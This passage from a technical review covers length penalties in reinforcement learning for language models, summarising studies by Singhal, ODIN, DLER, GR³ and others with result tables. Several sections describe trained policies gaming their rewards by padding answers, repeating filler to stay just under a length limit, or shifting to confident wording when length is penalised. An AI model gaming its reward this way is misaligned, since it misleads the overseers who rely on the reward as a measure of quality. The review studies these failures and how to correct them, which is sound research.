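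They then replaced the reward model with 1 − |n/L − 1|, a formula that depends only on an answer's length in tokens, n, and is highest when n equals the target L. They set L to 156 on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won against the starting model, with the mean length of its answers in brackets. Twelve simulated annotators built from OpenAI models compared the answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset.

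| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned score | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length only, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward that ignores an answer's content did as well as a reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because the judges favour long answers. That can't be the whole reason, because picking the longest of eight answers gained almost nothing on WebGPT and RLCD. They guess that the KL penalty also matters. Repetitive filler is improbable under the starting model and so incurs a large KL penalty, which makes adding detail a less penalised way to lengthen an answer. The results without the KL penalty support this on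 RLCD, and more weakly on WebGPT.

The WebGPT column also suggests that judges gave little credit for the ordinary policy's extra 112 tokens, since the length-only policy won almost as often with about half as many.

### What it cost to resist the growth

Singhal and colleagues next tried seven ways to limit length. The first four change the PPO stage, and the last three change how they trained the reward model. Each cell gives the mean length and the win rate against plain PPO, where 50% is parity. A dash means training failed to raise the reward or they reported no result.

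| Run | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Plain PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Scaled length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Long rollouts swapped for others | 127, 48% | – | – |
| KL penalty three times as strong | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Preference data balanced by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
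| Off-topic answers added as bad examples | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Only pairs the reward model found hard | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

The length penalty worked on one dataset out of three. On RLCD, answers grew by 13 tokens instead of 35, and the policy kept about 70% of the gain in learned score. The penalised policy won 44% of comparisons against plain PPO, more than the starting model's 37%. A judge that favours longer answers would exaggerate plain PPO's advantage, and nobody checked the result with human raters.

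On the other two datasets the reward did not rise. Singhal and colleagues take this as further evidence that PPO had been optimising length. That fits WebGPT, where hardly any gain remained once length was accounted for. It fits Stack less well, since over half the gain there was unrelated to length. An excessive penalty per token doesn't explain the pattern either. They set N to roughly the starting length (50 tokens on RLCD, 100 on WebGPT and 200 on Stack), so RLCD, where the reward did rise, had the largest penalty per token, 2% of a standard deviation, and Stack had the smallest, 0.5%. They also tried variants, such as a penalty that starts only past a threshold, and met similar failures, more often with the stricter versions.

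Replacing any rollout that ran more than 24 tokens past N with a random one from the batch was no more reliable. It succeeded only on WebGPT, where both this method and reward scaling shortened answers by about 100 tokens without a statistically significant loss against plain PPO. In runs that changed only the PPO stage, answers were nearly always shorter than plain PPO's but longer than the starting model's, and the learned score was always lower than plain PPO's.

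The most encouraging run in the table used balanced data instead of a length penalty. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until the better answer was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. On Stack, the policy trained on the resulting reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and beat plain PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%. Always choosing the longer answer would have scored 55.7% there, so the original reward model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, balancing only slightly reduced the correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt, from 0.67 to 0.62.

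They traced this to which comparisons are easy for a reward model. Over several passes through the data, the reward models' predicted preferences stayed close to even on most pairs. Most of the few confident predictions were on pairs where the longer answer had won. The confident errors usually came from scoring the longer answer higher when the human had chosen the shorter one. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

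Length bias depends on what the preferences are about. A reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained to recognise harmless answers gave somewhat higher scores to shorter ones (correlation about −0.3), and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless. A length penalty there would have pushed the policy further towards the short answers the reward model already favoured.

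### Comparing answers of equal length

If the judge favours long answers, a length penalty will look harmful even when it only removes padding. To account for this, *ODIN* trained many policies with different settings and plotted each one's win score against its average length. The line along the top of the points, called the Pareto front, shows the best score a method reached at each length. A method is better if its front is higher.

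The policies started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model whose answers averaged 220 tokens. The training reward came from a reward model of the same size, fitted to about 22,000 human comparisons. The team used PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm whose baseline is the score of the policy's most predictable answer. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 300 open-ended prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The win score is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so 50 means no change.

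The team tried fixed length penalties from 0.000001 to 0.001 points per token with ReMax and from 0.00005 to 0.001 with PPO. The penalty raised the front for both algorithms. They also tried reward clipping, which limits how high or low a score can go, so the policy gains nothing extra from exploiting very high scores. Some limits improved the win score at lengths close to the starting model's. A tight limit of 1 hindered learning with ReMax because it hid real differences between good answers. The team found no simple rule for choosing these settings, particularly when several interacted.

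These improvements are probably a little overstated. A front records the best result among many runs, each scored by a noisy judge on a few hundred prompts, so a method with more runs will tend to have a higher front by luck. The team reports that the runs with a length penalty contributed more points than those without one.

Their preferred solution, like balancing, changed the reward model. They gave it two outputs whose sum had to predict the human choices. One loss term pushed the first output to correlate with length and the second to have no correlation with it, and another kept the two outputs separate inside the model. They discarded the length output during reinforcement learning. Accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, and the correlation with length dropped to −0.03.

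With both algorithms, this reward model gave a higher front than the ordinary one with a length penalty, despite a smaller search over settings. Eight college students compared the best policies from each approach at three matched lengths, around 220, 238 and 265 tokens. They rated responses to 60 prompts per length, with at least three ratings per prompt. They preferred the two-output version at all three lengths, by a margin that grew with length. The panel was small, but unlike the GPT-4 results, its ratings don't depend on a model's judgement.

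Although the correlation between its scores and answer length was near zero, the new reward model still often scored the longer answer higher when people had preferred the shorter one. It agreed with people's choice in 82.4% of pairs where they had chosen the longer answer, but in only 45.4% of pairs where they had chosen the shorter. The ordinary reward model agreed in 39.3% of the latter.

### When padding earns nothing

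A fixed length penalty did much less damage in a setting where the model was not rewarded for length itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one model writes English descriptions of a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. A second model tries to reproduce those numbers from the description alone. The smaller the error, the higher the first model's reward.

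A model helps produce this reward, as with a learned score, but the reward measures the distance from a known right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

The describing model first learned to imitate summaries written by Claude, which used short paragraphs with bold headings, and it kept that style through the later training. The reward gave the model no incentive to drop useless words, and the KL penalty discouraged it from moving far from its initial style.

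One researcher later trained such pairs on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and subtracted a fixed penalty per token from the reward. Each run lasted 250 steps.

| Charge per token | Effect on the descriptions | Fraction of variance explained, against no charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28% shorter | +0.007 |
| 0.002 | about 40% shorter | −0.015 |
| 0.03 | a few words, sometimes nothing at all | below the level before reinforcement learning |

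The small gain at a penalty of 0.001 is probably noise. At that penalty the model seems to have cut words that didn't help the reconstruction, either by phrasing the same content more tersely or by dropping content that didn't help, but the experiment doesn't show which. Outputs in the two runs with smaller penalties were still getting shorter when the runs ended, so longer runs might have saved more tokens or lost more accuracy.

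At a penalty of 0.03, the descriptions mostly repeated the last few words of the text that the activation came from. This is sensible when descriptions must be very short, since the last words are a strong clue to the activation's numbers, but a human reader learns nothing new from it. No person or separate judge rated the descriptions. The quality measure was the same reconstruction error that training rewarded, so it could not show whether descriptions had become less useful to people while becoming more accurate for the second model.

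In Singhal and colleagues' experiments on WebGPT, the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so a length penalty had to cancel most of the reward the policy could gain. Here the extra words were a leftover habit that added almost nothing to the reward, and a penalty of a thousandth of a point was enough to remove more than a quarter of them. The two settings also differ in many other ways.

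### Penalties in mixed rewards

More recent training runs often add a length penalty to a reward that already has several parts. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, used GRPO with groups of eight to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts audio, to answer questions about recordings. Part of the reward came from checks on the answer's correctness and format. Another part was a learned score from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote a list of criteria for each question and marked every rollout against them.

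Longer reasoning tends to satisfy more criteria, so Yu and colleagues expected the policy to pad its reasoning with redundant or invented steps. They added a term δ·(1 − n/L), where n is the length of the reasoning. As with the scaled penalty, the constant part has no effect when GRPO compares rollouts, so the term acts as a fixed penalty of δ/L per token, and L affects only its size.

They report that the reasoning settled at a stable length and neither collapsed nor kept growing. The length penalty may not be the only cause, because they also dropped any criterion that all eight rollouts passed or all eight failed, which removed the reward for some things a longer answer might add. They measured quality by accuracy on multiple-choice tests, which a policy can't raise by writing answers that appeal to a judge. On the largest test, 5,000 questions about speech, accuracy rose from 60.6% for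 the starting model to 65.9%. This gain comes from the whole method, and the length penalty may account for little of it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained Qwen3-8B to write the next message that a particular person would send in a chat or a Reddit thread. The learned score came from a much larger model that compared the policy's message with the real one and rated, from 1 to 7, which of the two the person had written. A separate penalty applied to any message whose length fell outside a tolerance band around the length of the real message.

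The length band suits this task unusually well, because every training example includes a real message to measure against and because length helps distinguish model-written messages from real ones. Wang and colleagues found that the largest models they tested, including GPT-5, wrote long, hedged messages that sounded like an assistant. A one-sided penalty might have overcorrected by rewarding one-word replies.

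The study checked quality with a different model as judge and with 360 recruited people. People picked the trained policy's message over the real one 57% of the time in chats and 50% of the time on Reddit. Both results are close to the 50% expected of an indistinguishable imitation, but the study compared different kinds of reward, so they don't measure what the band contributed.

### A free zone that held, and one that did not

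*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison with and without a length penalty in a recent large run. The Tencent team trained two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to reason before answering. The training data mixed about 304,000 mathematics and science problems with 36,000 general prompts, such as writing requests and everyday conversation. Rewards for the problems came from checking the answers, while a 72-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to the general prompts from −5 to 5. The team used GRPO with groups of 16 and no KL penalty.

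In early runs, the answers to general prompts kept getting longer while the reasoning before them stayed short. Zeng and colleagues responded with two charges, both applied only to general prompts:

- The first depends on how many more tokens the answer has than the reasoning. It is zero up to a difference of 512, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 at 2,048.
- The second depends on the length of the answer. It is zero up to 1,024 tokens, then 0.00025 per token of the whole answer, and is fixed at 1 above 4,096.

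They added the two penalties and doubled the sum. The second penalty is less smooth than they describe, since an answer that grows from 1,024 to 1,025 tokens loses about half a point at once.

For a 3,000-token answer with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the first penalty term is 0.97 and the second is 0.75, so the rollout loses 3.4 points. If the policy lengthens its reasoning to 2,500 tokens and leaves the answer unchanged, the first term disappears and the rollout loses only 1.5 points. Zeng and colleagues wanted the policy to think more before answering general questions, but the formula doesn't distinguish real reasoning from filler.

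Zeng and colleagues compared training the 8-billion-parameter model with and without the length penalties. Without the penalties, the answers grew quickly while the reasoning barely changed in length. The penalties kept the answers shorter, and the answers and reasoning grew together. This shows that the penalties controlled length, but not that they improved the answers, because the researchers plotted only the lengths of the two runs and gave no quality scores for the run without penalties. The complete method did well on general benchmarks that use other models as judges, but those results also reflect the mixture of training data and the rest of the method.

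When Zeng and colleagues trained the same model only on general prompts, with the length penalty still in place, both the reasoning and the answers began to lengthen sharply after about 50 steps. The team stopped the run at around step 150. Length had grown gradually when the training also included mathematics and science problems, and the team concludes that the mixed training reduces reward hacking to some degree.

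The formula suggests why the penalty was not enough by itself. The penalty never exceeds 4 points, while the learned score spans 10. It also stops rising once an answer is both longer than 4,096 tokens and at least 2,048 tokens longer than the reasoning, so beyond that point a policy can lengthen its answers further without a larger penalty. Extra reasoning never increases the penalty, and reduces it while the answer is much longer than the reasoning.

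## How length penalties damage learning, and the repairs

In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty stopped the reward from rising on two of three datasets. An example with only two answers shows one way this can happen.

### When a short bad answer wins

Suppose a group contains a good answer of 400 tokens with a learned score of 0.9, and a bad answer of 40 tokens with a score of 0.2. Subtracting a fixed penalty per token gives:

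| | Good answer (400 tokens) | Bad answer (40 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 per token | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.002 per token | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The bad answer's reward overtakes the good one's at a penalty of about 0.0019. In a group of two, standardisation always gives the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1, however small the gap between them. At 0.002, the update therefore pushes the policy towards the bad answer as hard as it pushed towards the good one at 0.001. A penalty that is safe for one prompt can be too strong for another. If a good answer to a harder question takes 800 tokens, a penalty of 0.001 reduces its reward to 0.10, below the bad answer's 0.16.

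Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) show in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that subtracting a length penalty from the reward in GRPO adds differences in length to the advantage with a fixed weight, even when the rollouts hardly differ in quality. It follows from their formula that if all the rollouts in a group fail equally, standardisation scales the remaining difference, length, up to the usual size of an advantage, however small the penalty is. The group would have contributed nothing to the update without the penalty, but now it pushes the policy towards shorter failures. In their experiments, answers shrank quickly and the task reward fell at every penalty strength they tried.

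Length penalties can damage learning even when the reward is based on checking whether answers are correct. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often lowers accuracy. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) points out that too strong a penalty can push the reward for a long correct answer towards zero, which is what a wrong answer gets.

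*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why length is a poor stand-in for quality in a model that reasons before suggesting a search query. Reasoning can be short because the user's intent is obvious or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input. With a fixed penalty, the model passed through a low-penalty state in which it answered with little visible reasoning. As training continued, the penalty removed the reasoning faster than the model could learn to keep its queries relevant to the input. Rewarding an exact target length isn't a good alternative, because the model can reach the target by repeating itself.

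Subtracting a length penalty from the reward sometimes works. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a binary prediction task, gave truncated answers zero reward, and subtracted up to half a point in proportion to length. Both performance and efficiency improved. According to the paper, balancing the two will probably be harder in long-form writing, where length is part of what is asked for.

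### When a cut-off leaves nothing to compare

Some developers give zero reward to every rollout above a fixed length limit, so they don't have to choose a per-token penalty. If every rollout in a group exceeds the limit, every advantage in that group is zero, as in the other tied groups described earlier.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems with checked rewards, using 16 rollouts per prompt and a limit of 4,000 tokens. The model's answers had averaged between 4,000 and 13,000 tokens, depending on the test. At the start of training, all 16 rollouts received zero reward on nearly half of the prompts, mostly because they were too long.

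This can happen even on prompts where the policy sometimes succeeds. If 4% of its attempts are both correct and short enough, a group of 16 still contains no success about half the time. The groups that do produce a signal are mostly for easy questions, which the policy can already answer briefly, so training concentrates on those.

### When the straight line doesn't fit

A fixed penalty per token assumes that a reward model gives the same extra credit for every extra token. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested this on reward models built from Qwen2.5, an open family of language models. They trained a small neural network to predict a reward model's score from the answer's length alone. The predicted score rose in a nearly straight line up to 100 tokens and more slowly between 100 and 200. Beyond 200 tokens, they could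 not distinguish the relationship from noise.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.01 points of unearned credit per token up to 100 tokens, 0.004 per token from 100 to 200, and none after that. A 400-token answer then receives 1.4 points too many. A penalty of 0.01 per token, which is exactly right for answers of up to 100 tokens, takes away 4 points, so a 400-token answer with real content loses 2.6 points that it had earned. A weaker penalty would fix this but undercorrect the short answers.

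The exact shape probably depends on the preference data. Zhao and colleagues used one set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and scores from other reward models may keep rising with length well past 200 tokens.

### Charging only correct answers

The first repair is to apply the penalty only when an answer is correct. RLOO-LP, a method by Arora and Zanette, does this and also judges length relative to the prompt. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, give its reward as

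- 1 − α·f for a correct answer, and
- 0 for a wrong one.

To calculate f, the algorithm subtracts the mean length of correct answers to the same prompt from the answer's length, divides by the standard deviation of those lengths, and maps the result to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function. An answer of average length has an f of 0.5. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length receives 0.9, one that is a standard deviation longer receives 0.85, and one that is a standard deviation shorter receives 0.95. As long as α is below 1, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, so the reversal in the two-answer example cannot happen.

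Other methods adjust the penalty to the difficulty of the question. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) also penalises length only in correct answers, and penalises it less when few rollouts in the group are correct. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the Light-R1 model's developers capped the reward for shortening to stop lengths from collapsing early in training.

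Nohara and colleagues compared RLOO-LP with two other length-control methods, ALP and DRPO, in otherwise identical training runs with checked rewards. ALP subtracts a penalty that grows with the share of correct answers to the prompt. DRPO leaves the reward unchanged and gives shorter correct answers more weight. The team varied the strength of each method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then compared RLOO-LP with only ALP on two further models.

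Accuracy often rose with answer length, peaked at an intermediate length, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition. Its best score with ALP was 24.7%, at about 6,600 tokens per answer, compared with 19.5% at more than 12,000 tokens without a penalty. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised run.

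As the reasoning grew longer, the most common answer among many samples was correct on more problems, but individual samples differed from it more often. A moderate penalty can therefore make a single attempt more accurate, while a user who takes a majority vote over many attempts might prefer the longer reasoning. The three methods produced similar curves on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the length reached in training seems to have mattered more than the formula. The best penalty strength varied between methods and models, so developers still have to search for it.

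### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Li, Lou and colleagues proposed a method called GR³, which divides the reward by an amount that grows with length:

R′ = R / (1 + α·n/m)

Here n is the length of the rollout and m is the mean length in its group, which is 220 tokens in the two-answer example. With α = 0.33, the value used for mathematics and code, the good answer scores 0.56 after the penalty and the bad one 0.19. The order would flip only if α rose above 3.5, so multiplying reduces the risk of a flip but doesn't remove it. If the bad answer scored zero before the penalty, no value of α could put it ahead.

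For rewards of 0 and 1, this is equivalent to penalising only correct answers for length. With continuous rewards, the penalty grows with the score, so shortening a rollout earns little extra reward until its quality is reasonably good.

They choose the largest α that, in at least 99.9% of cases early in training, keeps a rollout with the highest reward and an average length from falling below its group's mean. They also discard groups in which every rollout has the maximum reward, since those rollouts would differ only in length.

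The following comparison used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 800 steps with checked rewards. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, with mean answer length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a penalty | 41.0 (12,885) | 87.2 (5,788) |
| Zero reward above 4,000 tokens | 32.5 (3,419) | 86.5 (1,438) |
| Zero reward above 8,000 tokens | 34.8 (6,684) | 87.6 (2,918) |
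| RLOO-LP, α = 0.01 | 41.4 (9,544) | 76.0 (1,349) |
| RLOO-LP, α = 0.2 | 41.3 (10,412) | 60.5 (1,265) |
| GR³ | 44.0 (8,760) | 88.7 (2,405) |

Fixed length limits hurt performance on AIME, where the problems need long reasoning. RLOO-LP held up there but lost 11 to 27 points on MATH500, an easier set. Li, Lou and colleagues blame the way it measures length in standard deviations. Correct answers to an easy question have almost the same length, so a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 tokens, an answer 20 tokens longer than average is two standard deviations out and receives most of the maximum penalty. On a hard question with a standard deviation of 3,000, the same 20 tokens add almost no penalty. One of their RLOO-LP models, asked to rotate a complex number by 90 degrees, wrote a single wrong line of reasoning and gave a wrong answer. GR³ instead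 divides by the mean length, which doesn't shrink towards zero as the policy becomes more consistent.

The developers ran this comparison themselves and tried only two strengths of RLOO-LP. Nohara and colleagues, who had no competing method to promote, found that RLOO-LP behaved much like the alternatives. The explanation about the standard deviation follows from the formula, but the size of the loss may depend on the set-up.

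A subtractive length penalty from the developers of the Kimi k1.5 model compares lengths within the group and also applies to wrong answers. Training with it collapsed, so Li, Lou and colleagues give no scores for it.

They also tested GR³ on larger models and with a learned score. The mathematics and code rows below come from 7-billion-parameter models, and the chat rows from an 8-billion-parameter model.

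| Test | Training reward | Starting model | Plain GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | checked | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| MATH500 | checked | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
| LiveCodeBench | checked | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | learned | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | learned | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |

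GR³ matched or beat plain GRPO everywhere except on code, where it scored less than a point lower, and its answers were 28% to 65% shorter. Li, Lou and colleagues think it sometimes does better because shorter answers concentrate the update on the tokens that matter. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

### Keeping the cut-off and changing the training around it

Liu and colleagues instead kept the plain 4,000-token limit and argued that earlier losses in accuracy came from the training algorithm. Their recipe, DLER, makes three changes.

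The first repair, used in ReLook, is to subtract each group's mean and then standardise advantages over the whole batch. Standardising within a group of 16 gives a lone success an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds. Cut-offs make lone successes more common. With batch standardisation, accuracy on AIME 2024 began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3 points higher at similar length, whereas under ordinary GRPO it kept falling.

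DLER also raises the upper limit of ratio clipping. About 1% of tokens hit the clipping limits, and many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that the model uses to start a new line of reasoning. Clipping removed their contribution to the update, and the policy settled too early on a narrow range of answers. With a higher limit, these tokens continued to contribute.

Finally, DLER discards any prompt whose rollouts all receive zero or all receive full reward, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. Without this step, prompts on which every rollout succeeded grew to almost 40% of the batch, and answers shrank to about 2,000 tokens under a 4,000-token limit. With it, answers shortened quickly and then lengthened again into the available space.

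Liu and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 40,000 competition problems. The larger model's average answer across five tests fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens. Accuracy rose on all five, by 0.2 points on AIME 2024 and 4.1 on a set of science problems. They then tried three more elaborate penalties inside the same recipe. None produced answers that were both shorter and more accurate than those from plain truncation, though each balanced length and accuracy differently. This fits the similar curves Nohara and colleagues found.

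On a stronger 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, DLER cut the average answer length by 55%, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled by 0.7, to the original model, and answers were still 46% shorter.

Li, Lou and colleagues also retested the released 7-billion-parameter DLER model. It scored 49.5% on AIME 2024, compared with the 55.6% that Liu and colleagues reported. The starting model scored 2.9 points higher than the DLER model in the same retest. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the retest matched the reported results almost exactly. The exam has only 30 problems, so a difference of two or three points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

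### From checked rewards to learned scores

Most of this evidence comes from training with rewards based on checking whether the answer is correct, where a longer solution scores higher only if the extra reasoning makes a correct answer more likely. A reward model can give higher scores for length itself, so the penalty has to work against the reward on every prompt.

Parts of these repairs don't transfer directly to learned rewards. RLOO-LP depends on whether an answer is correct, which a learned score doesn't establish. Li, Lou and colleagues tried using a threshold score instead, penalising length only above it. For every threshold they tried, the learned score ended below that of plain GRPO, and the answers became shorter than the starting model's. DLER's filter for tied groups would rarely take effect, because reward-model scores seldom tie. Batch-wise standardisation and the higher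 clipping limit don't depend on the kind of reward, but DLER's results don't show whether they help with a learned reward.

GR³ has a different problem because it multiplies the score by a factor that shrinks with length. This makes sense only if a score of zero means the response is worthless, but a reward model's zero is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score, for example, would make the length penalty much larger, and a negative score would improve as the rollout grew. In the chat experiment, Li, Lou and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each score with that of a reference answer and mapping the difference into the range from 0 to 1.

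They also had to reduce α to 0.00133, about 1/250 of the value used for mathematics. A rollout of twice the average length then loses only about 0.1% more of its reward than an average one, yet the trained model's answers were half as long as those from plain GRPO. This is probably because scores cluster near 1 as the policy improves, and standardisation magnifies the remaining differences. Answers lengthened early in training and shortened later, as this explanation predicts.

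In a second experiment with the same reward model, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a subtracted penalty of 0, 0.04 or 0.08 points per token, using four random seeds for each. The penalty shortened answers, but it also made the policy express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, which consists of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the shift.

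Lamparth and colleagues explain this as the policy moving from one flaw in the reward model to another, since features such as length and confident wording are correlated. It may also be partly that caveats take tokens, so a per-token penalty discourages them. Either way, a test of length and win rate alone could miss the damage. Li, Lou and colleagues tested their chat models on two benchmarks of that kind, so a similar shift under GR³ could have gone undetected.

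### Why correcting for length doesn't end over-optimisation

Length is only one of the features that a policy can exploit. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summarisation at several divergence limits, with and without a length term in the training objective. The length term changed the win rate at each level of divergence, and the model trained with it did better when they adjusted the comparison for length. But the win rate still rose and then fell as divergence grew, and the length term may have made the fall worse. At small divergences, the model trained with the term did worse than the one trained without it.

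They also measured how well the length of an answer predicted the change in its probability during training. The prediction was most accurate for small models and tight divergence limits. They hypothesise that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest feature. If so, length matters most early on, and a policy with more room to change can exploit features that a length correction doesn't address. The experiment covers one family of methods that learn from fixed pairs, so it gives only indirect evidence about GRPO or PPO with a length penalty.

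Length bias can instead be removed from the reward model before any policy trains against it, as *ODIN* did with its two outputs. Zhao and colleagues extended this idea to curved relationships between length and score. They fitted a curve of score against length, then continued training the reward model on human preferences with an added loss that penalised any correlation between its scores and the curve. They switched between training the reward model and refitting the curve every eight steps, so that the curve kept up with the changing scores.

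For the 7-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy changed as follows:

| Comparisons | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.8% | 69.0% |
| People preferred the longer answer | 80.1% | 71.2% |
| People preferred the shorter answer | 58.7% | 67.4% |

The small overall loss comes partly from the data, in which people chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs. Picking the best of eight answers with the corrected model raised the length-adjusted win rate from 70.3% to 72.8% and shortened answers from 170 to 146 tokens. But best-of-8 sampling moves the output distribution by only about 1.2 nats, and Zhao and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning. They also doubt that the right correlation with length is exactly zero, because people often want the extra detail in a longer answer.

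Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, changed the training data instead. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways, either changing the length while keeping the meaning or making the content worse while keeping the length. They counted an original pair as biased if a reference reward model's preference switched in most of the comparisons where only length had changed, which happened in 47% of pairs. They then retrained reward models on about 412,000 comparisons built from these cases. The corrected labels therefore depend on a model's output, and no person checked which answer was better once the lengths matched.

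When people had preferred a much shorter answer, the original reward model agreed with them 25% of the time and the best retrained model 51%. Guessing would score 50%, so retraining removed the preference for length without teaching the model to recognise the better answer. Accuracy on a general test of paired answers was 49% before retraining and 51% after. Even so, the PPO policy trained against one of the new reward models wrote answers 45% shorter than the policy trained against the original. Its length-adjusted win rate was 37%, compared with 19% for the original policy, while its unadjusted rate was only slightly higher, at 33% compared with 28%.

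Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers, including accuracy on comparisons, can distinguish a successful correction of this kind from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The trained policy writes different answers from those in the set, and the reward model may behave differently on them. None of the 30 published corrections they examined was published with enough evidence to tell these cases apart.

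They recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two starting policies, and reporting changes in confidence and flattery as well as length and correctness. Zhao and colleagues and Kim and colleagues did optimise against their corrected models, but mainly reported the lengths and win rates of the optimised answers. A policy whose answers had become shorter and overconfident could have done well on both measures.

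## Repetition penalties and hard limits on length

A length penalty lowers the reward by the same amount for a useful token as for a repeated one. If the penalty applies only above a threshold, as ReLook's does, repetition below that threshold isn't penalised. Some developers therefore add a penalty that applies only to repeated text, and a separate rule for rollouts that reach the token limit.

### Charging the repeated tokens

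Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, ran into repetition while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason at length about mathematics problems. They used PPO with a checked reward. The size of the reward also depended on the answer's length, up to a limit of 14,336 tokens:

- A correct answer received between 2 (very short) and 1 (close to the limit).
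- A wrong answer received between −10 (very short) and 0 (close to the limit).
- Any answer that reached the limit received −10.

The reward was meant to keep the policy working when it was unlikely to be right. But a wrong answer scores about −8.5 at 3,600 tokens and −0.2 at 12,900, so a policy that can't solve a problem gains by filling space and stopping just short of the limit. With enough training, the policy lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer new approaches.

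Their repetition penalty works as follows:

1. Slide a window of 40 tokens along the answer, one token at a time, and remember the contents of every window.
2. If a window exactly matches an earlier one, put a reward of −0.05 on each of its 40 tokens.
3. If a token lies inside several matching windows, leave its charge at −0.05.

Suppose the policy keeps repeating the sentence "So the total must be even, which means we check the next case." Counting each word and punctuation mark as one token, the sentence has 15 tokens. The first 40-token window that matches an earlier one starts at token 16 and ends at token 55, partway through the fourth copy.

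| Copies written | Tokens | Charged tokens | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 45 | −2.25 |
| 10 | 150 | 135 | −6.75 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 1,485 | −74.25 |

Up to three copies incur no penalty, and a policy can avoid the penalty entirely by changing a word in each copy. The penalty also applies to legitimate repeats of 40 tokens or more. ReLook's policy, for example, rewrites the whole page in each round, so the penalty would apply to all the code that a revision leaves unchanged.

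### Why the charge goes on the tokens

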